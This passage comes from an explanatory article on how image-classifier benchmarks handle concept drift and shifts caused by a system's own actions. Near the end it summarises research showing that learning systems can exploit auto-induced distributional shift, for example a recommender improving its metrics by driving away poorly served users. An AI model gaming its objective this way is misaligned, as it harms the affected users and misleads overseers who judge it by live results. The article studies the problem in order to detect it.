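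Ye and colleagues offer some indirect support for their classification of ImageNetV2. They tested three training methods that had matched or beaten ordinary training on datasets dominated by diversity shift. If correlation shift dominates ImageNetV2, they expected these methods to do worse than ordinary training there. Ordinary training reached 32.4% accuracy, and the three methods reached 31.9%, 31.0% and 28.3%. This fits the prediction, but the margin of error for the best of the three includes the ordinary training result. The methods might also have done worse for another reason, such as being less suited to a task with 1,000 classes.

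Neither measure predicts how many points of accuracy a classifier will lose. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of either shift doesn't indicate how hard a dataset is. Even a large diversity shift in backgrounds has no effect on a classifier that ignores them, while a small correlation shift can considerably reduce the accuracy of one that relies on them.

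## Concept drift: when the correct label for an image changes

Concept drift occurs when the relation between images and their labels changes after training. A classifier can then lose accuracy even if it still recognizes everything in its images. Correcting this requires new information about the labels, which more varied training images can't supply.

Research on data streams uses the term "concept drift" more broadly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies it to any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The paper calls a change in P(X) "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift, a division that *CaDrift* (2026) attributes to a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues. Even real drift includes more than changes in the rule or relation, because a rise in the prevalence of a disease also changes P(Y|X). The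 division still helps in choosing a response. According to *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), a change in P(Y|X) typically requires retraining or resetting the model, whereas a change in P(X) is only correlated with that need.

### Three changes that go by the same name

Sometimes the labelling rule changes. Taxonomists may split one species into two, or a social network may ban pictures that it used to allow. ImageNet provides a documented case, although researchers changed the rule on purpose to study the labels. The original annotators checked whether one proposed label fitted an image. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw several candidate labels for each of 10,000 validation images and chose one for each distinct object. Under the new rule, the same photograph of a mug beside a keyboard can have two correct labels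 instead of one.

An unrecorded cause can also change the relation between image and outcome while every definition stays the same. If a new drug halves one-year deaths among patients with a certain finding on a scan, the same scan now predicts a lower risk of death. Widmer and Kubat (1996), whom Koh and colleagues cite, call such causes "hidden contexts". The closest image example is RxRx1, the WILDS dataset of treated cells, where a richer growth medium can make cells look as if they had received a treatment. The accuracy gap of about ten points on new batches doesn't measure this effect alone, because it also includes ordinary changes in how the cells look.

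The third change is in the objects themselves, which may look different from one decade to the next. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the gender of American high-school students from yearbook portraits taken before 1970. Its accuracy was 98.0% on held-out portraits from the same decades and 79.5% on later ones. This is class-conditional shift, because hairstyles and clothes changed but the correct labels did not. A boy with long hair would have been labeled "male" in either period.

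### Why a robust classifier fails under a new rule

Suppose a classifier sorts lung nodules into benign and suspicious and makes no errors under the current guideline. A new guideline then changes the label of 8% of the images. The classifier still gives the same answers, so its accuracy falls to 92%. Training it to cope with noise, new scanners or unfamiliar patients would not raise its accuracy, because it already classifies every nodule correctly under the old guideline.

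The more accurate a classifier was under the old guideline, the less accurate it is on the affected images. A classifier that was right 95% of the time on every kind of nodule is still right on 95% of the unaffected images, but on only 5% of the affected ones, because there are only two possible labels. Its overall accuracy is 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 5%, or 87.8%. If it had made no errors under the old guideline, its overall accuracy would now be 92%, and its accuracy on the affected images would be zero.

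The developer can't detect the change from the images, because they come from the same distribution as before. The classifier's features, answers and confidence scores therefore have the same distribution too, so an alarm based on any of them goes off as often as if the guideline had stayed the same.

A few labels made under the new guideline are enough to reveal the drift. If the classifier was perfect under the old guideline, a single disagreement shows that something has changed, and 36 randomly chosen images have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it was right 95% of the time, its error rate rises from 5% to 12.2%, and about 80 labels would detect that rise roughly 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. The check only works if the annotators know about the new guideline, because labels made under the old one will agree with the classifier as often as before.

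Knowing the new rule can be more useful than having new labels. If the guideline lowers the threshold for a suspicious nodule from 8 mm to 6 mm, and the dataset records each nodule's diameter, the developer can relabel the whole training set without consulting a radiologist. When taxonomists merge two species, the developer only has to add the classifier's probabilities for them. Splitting a species is harder because someone has to decide which new species each old photograph shows, and the photograph may not show enough detail to tell.

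### The nearest candidates among image benchmarks

Yearbook and FMoW-Time, the two image datasets in Wild-Time, contain dated images. So do CLEAR, a set of Flickr photographs described in *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022), and the much larger collections of web images and captions assembled for *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023). *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) instead keeps ImageNet's validation images and replaces their labels.

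| Benchmark | What varies | Does the labelling rule change? | Does P(Y given X) change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Fashion, lighting, photographic style | No sign of it | Only for portraits that leave the label uncertain |
| FMoW-Time | Landscape, sensors, land use | No sign of it | Possibly, where an image doesn't reveal a building's use |
| CLEAR | Products, clothes, events | No | Very little |
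| TiC-CLIP (classification) | Images and the wording of captions | Possibly, as word use changes | Probably for some classes, but by an unknown amount |
| Relabelled ImageNet | Labels only | Yes | Yes |

### Yearbook and FMoW-Time

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) call the loss of accuracy on Yearbook "consistent with covariate and concept drift". They define concept drift as a change in P(Y|X), so that identical inputs may have different labels at different times. Almost any kind of shift can reduce accuracy, so the loss is weak evidence for which of the two occurred.

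Changing hairstyles could fit both descriptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the share of girls with long hair stays at 90%, while the share of boys with long hair rises from 5% to 40%. With equal numbers of boys and girls, the probability that a student with long hair is a girl falls from 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95 to 0.90/1.30 ≈ 0.69. For a classifier that looks only at hair, P(Y|X) has changed. For the whole portrait, the probability may hardly change, because the face is usually enough to tell boys from girls. The portraits are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some will be ambiguous, and for those P(Y|X) does change, though the cause is still the students' appearance and not the meaning of the label.

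The pattern over time also suggests that changes in appearance caused the drop in accuracy on Yearbook. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated and was higher on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Changing fashions explain this more easily than a lasting change in the labelling rule, after which accuracy should not have recovered. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) likewise describes the shift as a gradual change in photographic style, lighting and fashion.

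For many different cutoff years, Holzinger and Colletti trained 12 networks on all the portraits up to that year and tested them on later ones. They also tested nine pre-trained image models, training only a linear classifier on top of each. Their best convolutional networks averaged about 92.8% on the period in which training ended and about 79% on later periods, a loss of nearly 14 points. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure started lower, at about 69.3%, and lost only 7.1 points. The pre-trained models lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

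They conclude that the networks that fit their own period best also degrade fastest. This is true in percentage points, but guessing already gives about 50% on this task, so the small network had less accuracy above chance to lose. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 32% for the largest convolutional network. The convolutional network was also much more accurate in later years, so it is the better choice of the two. The results for the pre-trained models need caution for a different reason, because those models learned from modern image collections and had probably seen the later hairstyles even when their linear classifiers had not.

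Accuracy fell less, from 58.1% to 54.1%, on FMoW-Time, a version of the WILDS satellite dataset FMoW that is split by date. *Tracking Adaptation Time* attributes the shift to environmental changes, new sensors and changing land use. Changing land use could cause concept drift. If many warehouses became flats without visible alteration, the same image would be more likely to show a residential building. But as in FMoW, no building appears in both training and testing, so the benchmark can't distinguish converted warehouses from new buildings that the classifier doesn't recognize. Yao and colleagues put 2015 in the training period, whereas *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists it in the test period, so scores from the two papers may not be comparable.

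None of the 12 other training methods that Yao and colleagues tried did better than ordinary training on FMoW-Time. On Yearbook, the best of them raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 84.3%, but that gain is smaller than the 6.2-point standard deviation across ordinary training runs.

Wild-Time is unlikely to include a change in the labeling rule, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance falls gradually from one period to the next, and a new diagnostic guideline usually takes effect on a particular date. Their clearest example of concept drift comes from text. Paper titles about attacks on neural networks used to belong mainly to computer security, and later became more common in machine learning. The same words came to suggest a different category, and the labels reflect the change because people assigned them when the papers appeared.

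### CLEAR and TiC-CLIP

CLEAR covers 2004 to 2014. For each of ten periods, Lin and colleagues used CLIP to find likely photographs of ten subjects, such as cameras, buses and people in costume. Crowdworkers then removed the wrong ones, about 20%. Each period has 300 images in each of 11 classes (the ten subjects and a background class), so there is no label shift. A linear classifier trained on the first period was 90% accurate on images from that period and 82% on images from the last.

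Lin and colleagues observe that everyday use of the word "camera" widened during those years to include the cameras in smartphones. This would be concept drift if a photograph of a phone had counted as "not a camera" in the early data and as "camera" in the later data. But the same procedure produced the labels for every period, years after people had uploaded the photographs, so the classes have roughly the meaning the crowdworkers gave them, whatever the date of the image. P(X|Y) did change, as new models of phone and laptop appeared. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) still uses the benchmark, training on a version with 100 classes and about 109,000 images per year.

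TiC-CLIP comes closer to testing concept drift, because its labels are as old as its images. Its largest collection has 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from 2014 to 2022, dated by when a web crawler first found them. For the classification test, Garg and colleagues kept images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class and were similar enough to that class's definition. They noticed that the images in the class "mask" shifted from masquerade masks towards surgical ones.

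Much of that is a change in what the images show, but P(Y|X) may have changed too. Someone who posted a photograph of a shopper in a surgical mask in 2015 might well have mentioned the mask, but in 2021 masks were unremarkable and the caption might have named only the shopping basket. The label for the same picture would then depend on the year. An evaluator could look for this by comparing the captions of nearly identical images from different years.

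The published scores don't isolate concept drift. Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with OpenCLIP models trained on data up to 2022. On the classification test, the older models did only about 1% worse on average, and about 4% worse on motor vehicles. They did about 8% worse at matching images from 2021 and 2022 with their captions, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. But a model can get new cars or a new disease wrong because they are unfamiliar, even if no word has changed its meaning. The two groups of models were also trained on different data collections, so they differ in more than age.

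Both benchmarks encourage developers to reuse old data, which suits changes in appearance but can be harmful when the labelling rule changes. Garg and colleagues found that continuing to train the previous model while replaying all the old data worked about as well as starting again each year, with 2.7 times less computation. But if a developer has 10,000 nodule images labelled under the old guideline and adds 1,000 labelled under the new one, about ten in every 11 labels will be out of date for the kinds of nodule that the new guideline reclassified. A classifier trained on the mixture will keep giving the old answer for those nodules. Lin and colleagues favoured recent images within a fixed amount of storage, which raised accuracy on the next period from 89.4% to 91.1%. Under a new rule, however, the affected old labels are wrong, and the developer should correct or discard them rather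 than give them less weight.

### Relabelled ImageNet

The new labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* are the closest thing to a pure change in P(Y|X) on natural images. The images are identical, so P(X) is unchanged and any difference in a classifier's score comes from the labels. The paper reports that the new labels remove more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Judged by the new labels, recent models had begun to be right more often than the original labels used to grade them.

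Most of this relabeling used a better method to correct labels that were wrong or incomplete, while the meaning of classes such as "goldfish" stayed the same. A revised diagnostic guideline is different because the old labels were correct when doctors assigned them.

Relabelling can also make a wrong answer right. If it adds "keyboard" to a photograph labelled "mug", a classifier that answered "keyboard" becomes right, and one that answered "mug" is still right. Only images that lose their old label resemble the nodules in the earlier example. Since both sets of labels are available, an evaluator could score these images separately and see how often classifiers repeat the old label. However, many of these old labels will be scattered mistakes, with no common rule for a classifier to learn.

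### Drift benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies use "concept drift" for image streams in which the labelling rule stays the same. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a classifier has to recognize vehicles in small colour images, and a new group of images, called "fliers", enters the stream at time step 3,501. The correct label for the earlier kinds of image doesn't change. The monitoring method could detect a new rule, though, because it uses the true outcomes to check whether events happen as often as the classifier's probabilities imply.

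*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) introduces a stream of images with subtle drift, after its method essentially solved the established streams. The task is to identify which data points the drift affects, not to classify images correctly under a revised labeling rule.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests concept drift with a synthetic stream in which the class labels are remapped while the images stay the same. Its system estimates the type of drift and chooses a response, such as recalibrating the model, handing cases to a person or retraining. The system uses three warning signals. Two of them, the distance between old and new image features and the average uncertainty of the predictions, cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. The third compares the classifier's confidence with its accuracy, which requires labels.

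The system also has a safeguard that works for any type of drift. It requests labels for n randomly chosen recent images, measures the error rate R̂ on them, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate,

U = R̂ + rad(n, δ),

where rad is a margin that shrinks as n grows, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is ever too low. If U exceeds a chosen threshold, the system stops relying on the classifier. For a single check, a standard margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With δ at 5% and 8 errors in 100 labels, the upper limit is 20%. With 80 errors in 1,000 labels, it is 12%. The margin that Lamaakal and colleagues need is wider still, because it has to hold over the whole period of use. Showing that a classifier is still safe can therefore take many more labels than noticing that it has become worse.

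They report almost no safety violations at moderate cost on the synthetic stream and on streams made from Camelyon17 and DomainNet. Only the synthetic stream tests a new labelling rule, because the hospital changes in Camelyon17 and the image style changes in DomainNet.

Synthetic streams capture concept drift, and relabelled ImageNet changes the labels of real images, so the claim that no image classification benchmark captures concept drift is too broad. But neither provides a set of real images with labels from before and after a documented change of rule, such as a revised diagnostic guideline. A specialist dataset of that kind may exist, but the commonly used robustness benchmarks don't include one.

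### Whether models could learn anything from such a benchmark

Koh and colleagues considered clinical concept drift when they built WILDS but did not include it. They wanted every dataset to have "potential leverage", meaning that the training data should contain something from which a model could learn to handle the shift. In Camelyon17, for example, a model may learn to ignore staining from the differences between three hospitals. They doubted that a benchmark could provide such leverage for an abrupt change in how doctors carry out a procedure. They also noted that medical privacy laws often prevent researchers from sharing data.

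The objection is sound for the kind of test WILDS provides. A model trained under the old guideline cannot predict that the threshold will move to 6 mm rather than 10 mm. If a benchmark simply scored such models under the new guideline, the best possible classifier for the old task would get 92%, and a method could score higher only by luck. The ranking would mostly reflect accuracy on the 92% of images whose labels stayed the same, which an ordinary test set already measures.

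The objection applies less to a benchmark that supplies the missing information and tests how well a system uses it. Such a benchmark could let the system request labels made under the current rule, and record how many it needed to notice the change and how accurate it was after updating. It could also supply the text of the new guideline, which would suit models that accept written instructions. Methods can differ a great deal in how efficiently they use the labels or the text. For instance, if all the reclassified nodules are between 6 and 8 mm, a system that works this out can request new labels for that range only and keep the rest of the training set unchanged.

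Such a test would need some streams in which only the images change and some in which nothing changes, because otherwise a system that always raised the alarm would get a perfect detection score. Remapping whole classes would also make the test too easy. Swapping the labels of two out of ten equally common classes changes 20% of the labels, so a random sample of 14 labels has a 96% chance of including at least one that changed. Real revisions tend to affect borderline cases, where annotators disagree even under a fixed rule, so a few disagreements are only weak evidence that the rule has changed.

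Privacy is a smaller obstacle here than for most medical benchmarks, because the images don't have to be new. Radiologists could label an existing public collection of scans twice, once under each version of a guideline. This would be expensive and would work only for labels that doctors assign by looking at the image, not for outcomes such as survival.

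## Shifts caused by the system's own actions

Performative shift occurs when deploying a system or acting on its predictions changes the images or labels it receives later. A filter that blocks certain pictures gives people a reason to disguise them, and a robot that turns left changes what its camera records next. By contrast, a new hospital or a revised guideline changes a classifier's data independently of the classifier.

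A fixed test set can't measure shifts caused by the system's own actions, because its images and labels are the same whichever model is tested. Koh and colleagues say they restricted WILDS to settings in which the data distribution does not depend on the model, which excludes the feedback loops found in recommendation systems, decision systems and fraud detection. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet can't measure these shifts either.

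### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the dependence with a distribution map. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

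where Z is an input with its outcome and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first one brings about. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

Suppose a photo app predicts how many thousand likes a typical landscape photograph will get, and shows photographs with higher predictions to more people. If the prediction is θ, the photographs get 1 + 0.5θ thousand likes on average. The developer uses squared error, so each retraining sets the new prediction to the average number of likes under the old one. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A prediction of 2 matches the average it produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

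Data collected before deployment can rank models wrongly in this situation. In data collected while the prediction is 0, the average is 1, so a prediction of 1 has a squared error of 0 and a prediction of 2 has a squared error of 1, ignoring the random variation between photographs, which affects both equally. Once deployed, the prediction of 1 raises the average to 1.5 and has an error of 0.25, whereas the prediction of 2 raises the average to 2 and has no error. A newer test set has the same problem, because it reflects the influence of the model in use when it was collected, not the candidate's influence.

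Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. In the photo app, ε is 0.5 while γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by εβ/γ, or 0.5. If higher predictions instead reduced the average to 1 − θ, ε would be 1, and the predictions would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

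The theorem gives little assurance about image classifiers, because the loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more natural for image classifiers, since two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions and so have the same effect on users.

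*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops all conditions on the distribution map. It proves that any online algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A single stable model doesn't always exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, no model is stable because the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A system that alternated between predictions just below and just above 0.5 would see equal numbers of ones and zeros, and 0.5 would be the best fit to them. The 2026 result presumably refers to the stability of such a mixture of models.

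### Decisions that determine which images get labels

A classifier's decisions often determine which images anyone checks. Suppose a skin clinic takes a biopsy only when a classifier puts the risk of cancer above 5%. The clinic sees 1,000 dark lesions, of which 300 are malignant, and 1,000 pale ones, of which 100 are malignant. The classifier rates every dark lesion above 5% and every pale lesion at 2%, so the clinic finds 300 cancers and misses 100. The classifier's sensitivity is 75%, but it appears to be 100% in the clinic's records because the clinic only biopsied lesions the classifier had flagged.

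Retraining on the biopsy results can't correct the 2% estimate, because no pale lesion has a result. The classifier has excluded pale lesions from its own future training data, so reweighting that data can't restore them. If the clinic's database records lesions without a biopsy as benign, the retrained classifier will learn that pale lesions are never malignant.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the probability of a positive label as P(Y=1 | X=x, θ), so it can depend on the deployed model θ as well as the image x. In the clinic's database, the recorded label of a pale lesion depends on the model in this way, but the disease itself does not.

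The clinic needs some labels that don't depend on the classifier. If it took biopsies of a random 5% of pale lesions, it would expect to find about five cancers in 50 lesions. Each would count for 20, so the clinic would estimate 100 cancers in total. Doctors could rarely justify random biopsies, but they can follow patients and record cancers that appear later. The clinic could also run the classifier silently at first, as Kelly and colleagues did in the London screening services.

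Researchers can simulate this kind of feedback with an existing dataset if every image has a label. They hide the labels of all images the classifier doesn't flag, retrain it on the rest, and compare its measured accuracy with its accuracy on the full set.

### Retraining on the model's own labels

Some photo services use a model to suggest tags, and users may accept them without checking. If a developer later trains a new model on those tagged photographs, some of the training labels will be the old model's predictions. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) ran this process with image classifiers in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round they added m images with human labels and k images labelled by the newest model, then retrained from scratch on all the data collected so far.

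All the images came from the same distribution, so P(X) was constant. P(Y|X) changed in the training data, even though the correct labels stayed the same. Researchers can therefore measure the damage with a fixed, human-labeled test set, but they have to run the rounds and test after each one.

The amount of damage depends on how the model labels ambiguous images. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of healthcare workers in which nurses are twice as common as doctors and nothing in the picture tells them apart. A classifier that always chooses the likelier answer labels all the new photographs "nurse", so the share of nurses in the data grows. A classifier that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time preserves the share, but it is right on only 5/9 of the photographs (56%), compared with 67% for the first classifier.

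They call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the proportions in the training data to within an error δ. Provided that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the bias in the predictions can never exceed the original bias by more than

δ (m + k) / m.

In the long run, the model supplies a share k/(m+k) of the labels. If it predicts "nurse" too often by a points, the share of "nurse" labels in the training data is a × k/(m+k) points too high, and the next model adds at most δ to that error. If each model adds the full δ, the error levels off when a = δ + a × k/(m+k), which gives the formula a = δ(m+k)/m. This limit is five times δ when the model supplies 80% of new labels and twice δ when it supplies half of them.

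Taori and Hashimoto tested this on two image tasks. The first used CIFAR-5m, which contains five million synthetic images in the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They resampled it so that half the images showed dogs, and tracked the share of predictions that were "dog". The second used imSitu, a dataset of photographs of activities, and the model had to name the activity and the people and objects involved. They tracked how often the model predicted "female" for activities in which 60% to 80% of the labels were female.

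| | CIFAR-5m | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| Images at the start | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| New images per round | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rounds | 90 | 16 |
| Tracked share in the original data | 50% | 70% |
| Effect with 80% model labels | Rise of 0.8 points | From 90% to 97% |
| Effect with 50% model labels | Rise of 0.3 points | From 90% to 95% |

The feedback was almost harmless on CIFAR-5m. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points with 80% model-generated labels and by 2.4 points with 50%, because the training set had grown to ten times its original size. When Taori and Hashimoto removed the benefit of more data by training on only 50,000 images in every round, the share of dogs rose further.

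Before any feedback, the first model on imSitu predicted "female" 20 points too often. Five times 20 points is 100, and twice 20 is 40, so the limit exceeds 100% in both settings and doesn't constrain anything. The loop added only 7 or 5 points, depending on the setting, so most of the final excess came from ordinary training. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male.

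These results probably don't show how large the effect would be in a real photo service. Users would correct some of the wrong tags, which would weaken the feedback. They might also upload more of the pictures that the service tags well, which the experiment rules out by keeping the distribution of images constant.

### People who adapt to the classifier

People may change their images to get the answer they want. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction known as strategic classification. A person with features x chooses the altered features x′ that maximize

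u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

the benefit of the classifier's answer minus the cost of the change. The correct label stays the same.

In one simulation of credit scoring, applicants want a low predicted risk of default. They change their features from x to x′ to maximize the benefit, −θ·x′, minus a penalty equal to the squared size of the change divided by 2ε, where θ is the classifier's weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ for the features that applicants can alter. Applicants therefore make the largest changes to whichever of those features the classifier weights most heavily.

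The data were financial records, but the same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose an online marketplace blocks photographs of counterfeit handbags using a score that weights logo visibility by 2 and bag shape by 0.5. If ε is 0.1, sellers reduce the logo's visibility by 0.2 and alter the bag's apparent shape by 0.05. If the filter relies more on shape after retraining, sellers will photograph the bags from odd angles. The bags are still counterfeit, so this is a class-conditional shift, and the classifier's own weights determine its direction.

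A real filter would be a neural network, whose weights sellers can't see. They would have to try different edits to find out which get through, so they would respond more slowly and less precisely than the formula suggests.

ImageNet-A resembles a record of such adaptation, because its builders kept images that ResNet classifiers got wrong, just as a seller keeps the pictures that pass the filter. But the collection has been fixed since it was published. A newer classifier may have different weaknesses, and its score on ImageNet-A doesn't show how people would exploit them.

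### Actions that choose the next image

If a self-driving car steers slightly too far to the right, its next camera image will show the road from further right. Developers often train driving networks by imitation, using images recorded while an expert drove and the expert's steering as the label. The expert stays in the lane, so the recordings give the network little training on the views from the edge of the road that it will encounter as soon as it makes a mistake.

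Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how the errors accumulate. Let e be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's on the expert's own images, and let each step of a journey cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the network's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to

T² e.

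The square arises because a car that has left the road may go wrong at every remaining step. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most te. If e is 0.001 and the car never recovers from a mistake, a journey of 100 steps has 4.9 wrong steps on average. A classifier with the same error rate would make 0.1 errors on average on 100 separate images. Doubling the journey to 200 steps almost quadruples the number of wrong steps, to 18.8.

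Their method, DAgger, corrects the training data. The network drives, the expert supplies the right action for each image that the network reaches, and the developer adds these images to the training set and retrains. The excess cost is then at most about

u T e,

where e is now the error rate on the images that the network itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the excess grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the journey, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

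Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a simple controller that steered using a tiny version of each screen image. Training on more of a human expert's laps didn't reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were so alike that they contained little about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller stopped falling off.

The same problem makes recorded images a poor test of driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving networks in CARLA, a simulator, and compared each network's steering error on recorded images with its success rate when it drove. In a town not used for training, two networks had the same mean squared steering error, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

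Across networks, the strength of the correlation between steering error and success was only 0.39 when the recordings came from a forward-facing camera on the expert's car. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 with two extra cameras pointing to the sides. These additions supply some of the views a car has after a mistake, so their effect is good evidence that missing views are part of the problem.

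The correlation of 0.39 may understate the relation, because Codevilla and colleagues calculated it after discarding the half of the networks with the largest steering errors, and narrowing the range this way usually weakens a correlation. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, still found an even weaker relation in a test with more towns and longer routes. They give two reasons besides accumulating errors: recorded driving is mostly uneventful, and averaging the errors counts a harmless deviation the same as an equally large one that causes a crash. When they gave more weight to images on which the network was uncertain, the correlation improved by more than 13% over earlier measures.

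### When causing a shift improves the score

A system can also score better by making its data easier to predict. In a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, brightly coloured photographs in an app become popular with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and dull ones with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ, while the app predicts 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. At the stable value of θ, 0.25, the app predicts 75% for bright photographs, 75% of them become popular, and the average squared error is 0.188. The error is lowest, at 0.183, when θ is one third. The app then predicts 83% for bright photographs, although only 77% become popular. The exaggerated prediction scores better because it makes the outcomes more uniform.

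Ordinary retraining stops at 0.25 because it fits the model to the current data without accounting for the model's influence on that data. A developer who deployed several versions and kept the one with the best live results would move towards one third, even without intending to manipulate anyone.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They argue that a system should not exploit such changes when its designers would object. In one test, an action lowers the current reward but raises the next one, so a system meant to consider only the current reward should avoid it. Some learning systems took the action anyway once an outer training loop began copying the best-performing learners. Q-learning,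 a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed in some cases. Moving the learners between copies of the environment removed the incentive, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

They also built a toy model of content recommendation, in which systems with a strong outer loop improved their results by changing the population of users. The same could happen with an image classifier. Suppose a tagging service is 95% accurate for one half of its users and 75% accurate for the other half, or 85% overall. If bad tags drive away half of the second group, overall accuracy rises to 88.3%, although the classifier is no better on any photograph. The service has caused a subpopulation shift, and judging it by live accuracy alone would reward that shift. Reporting accuracy and the number of users for each group would reveal it.

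These experiments show that such incentives can affect learning systems in simple environments, but not how often deployed image classifiers behave this way. Training a classifier once on a fixed dataset doesn't reward it for changing its users, so the risk arises mainly when developers repeatedly select models by their live results.

### Whether any image benchmark tests these shifts

A benchmark for performative shift has to let each model affect the data it is tested on. The requirements depend on how the model affects that data.

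| How the model affects the data | What the test needs | Nearest existing test with images |
|---|---|---|
| Its decisions determine which images get labels | Full labels, revealed only where the model's decisions would reveal them | A simulation on a fully labelled dataset |
| It labels its own training data | Repeated retraining with a fixed mix of human and model labels | The experiments of Taori and Hashimoto |
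| People change their images | People, or a model of how they respond | Adversarial attacks on each classifier |
| Its actions choose the next image | An environment that produces the next image | Closed-loop driving simulators |

WILDS and the ImageNet-based benchmarks do not capture shifts caused by the system's own actions, but tests of adversarial robustness capture an extreme form of adaptation to the system. These tests search for a small change to each image that makes the classifier under test fail, so the test images depend on the model. The attacker typically has full access to the classifier and may change each pixel only slightly, whereas a seller of counterfeit handbags trying to avoid detection has little access but can take a completely different photograph.

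Taori and Hashimoto's work is a published experiment, not yet a benchmark. Their code is public, so others can repeat the loop, but a benchmark would also need a fixed number of rounds, a fixed mix of labels, an agreed score and results for competing methods. Entrants would have to submit a training procedure instead of a file of predictions, because the model is retrained each round. Such a test would take a lot of compute. One pass through the training data in each of the 90 rounds on CIFAR-5m adds up to about 25 million images, 500 times as many as in the first round alone. Taori and Hashimoto also retuned the training settings as the dataset grew.

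Researchers noted in 2022 that most experiments on performative prediction used simple models, such as linear ones with Gaussian data, because the theory allows people to respond to predictions in almost any way and few datasets record how they respond. The 2026 work on stable models doesn't provide a standard image test either. A specialist image benchmark for these shifts may exist, but the common collections of robustness tests don't include one.

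Closed-loop simulators test shifts caused by the system's own actions, but for driving, not classification. In CARLA, the network's steering determines where the car is and therefore what the camera shows next, whereas in a classification set, a wrong answer about one image does not affect the next image. CARLA's main score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations, so it measures the consequences of a whole sequence of actions. A car can still score well if it drifts and recovers, or fail because of a single badly timed turn.

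Some driving benchmarks do not run in a closed loop. Aich and colleagues describe NAVSIM as simulating a planned route for a short time over recorded sensor data, without letting other road users react. It can detect that a plan would lead to a collision, but it has limited ability to show how errors accumulate or how other drivers respond. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios so that unusual ones, such as those with the most bystanders or with atypical road layouts, appear only in testing. Its models predict the paths of road users from recorded positions and maps. The predictions do not affect what those road users do, so it tests distribution shift with the same limit as WILDS.

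Simulated images look different from real ones, and simulated drivers behave as their programmers decided. Aich and colleagues therefore repeated part of their study with a camera-equipped model car on a real route with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. Their uncertainty-weighted measure improved the correlation more there than in simulation, though a small vehicle on one kind of route covers few of the situations that a car meets in traffic.

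## Matching a deployment to the benchmark evidence

To apply benchmark results to a deployment, a developer has to list how the data there will differ from the training data, identify the type of each shift, and look for a benchmark that tests something similar. Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy is a useful example because researchers observed nurses using it in ordinary clinics. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early.

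### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

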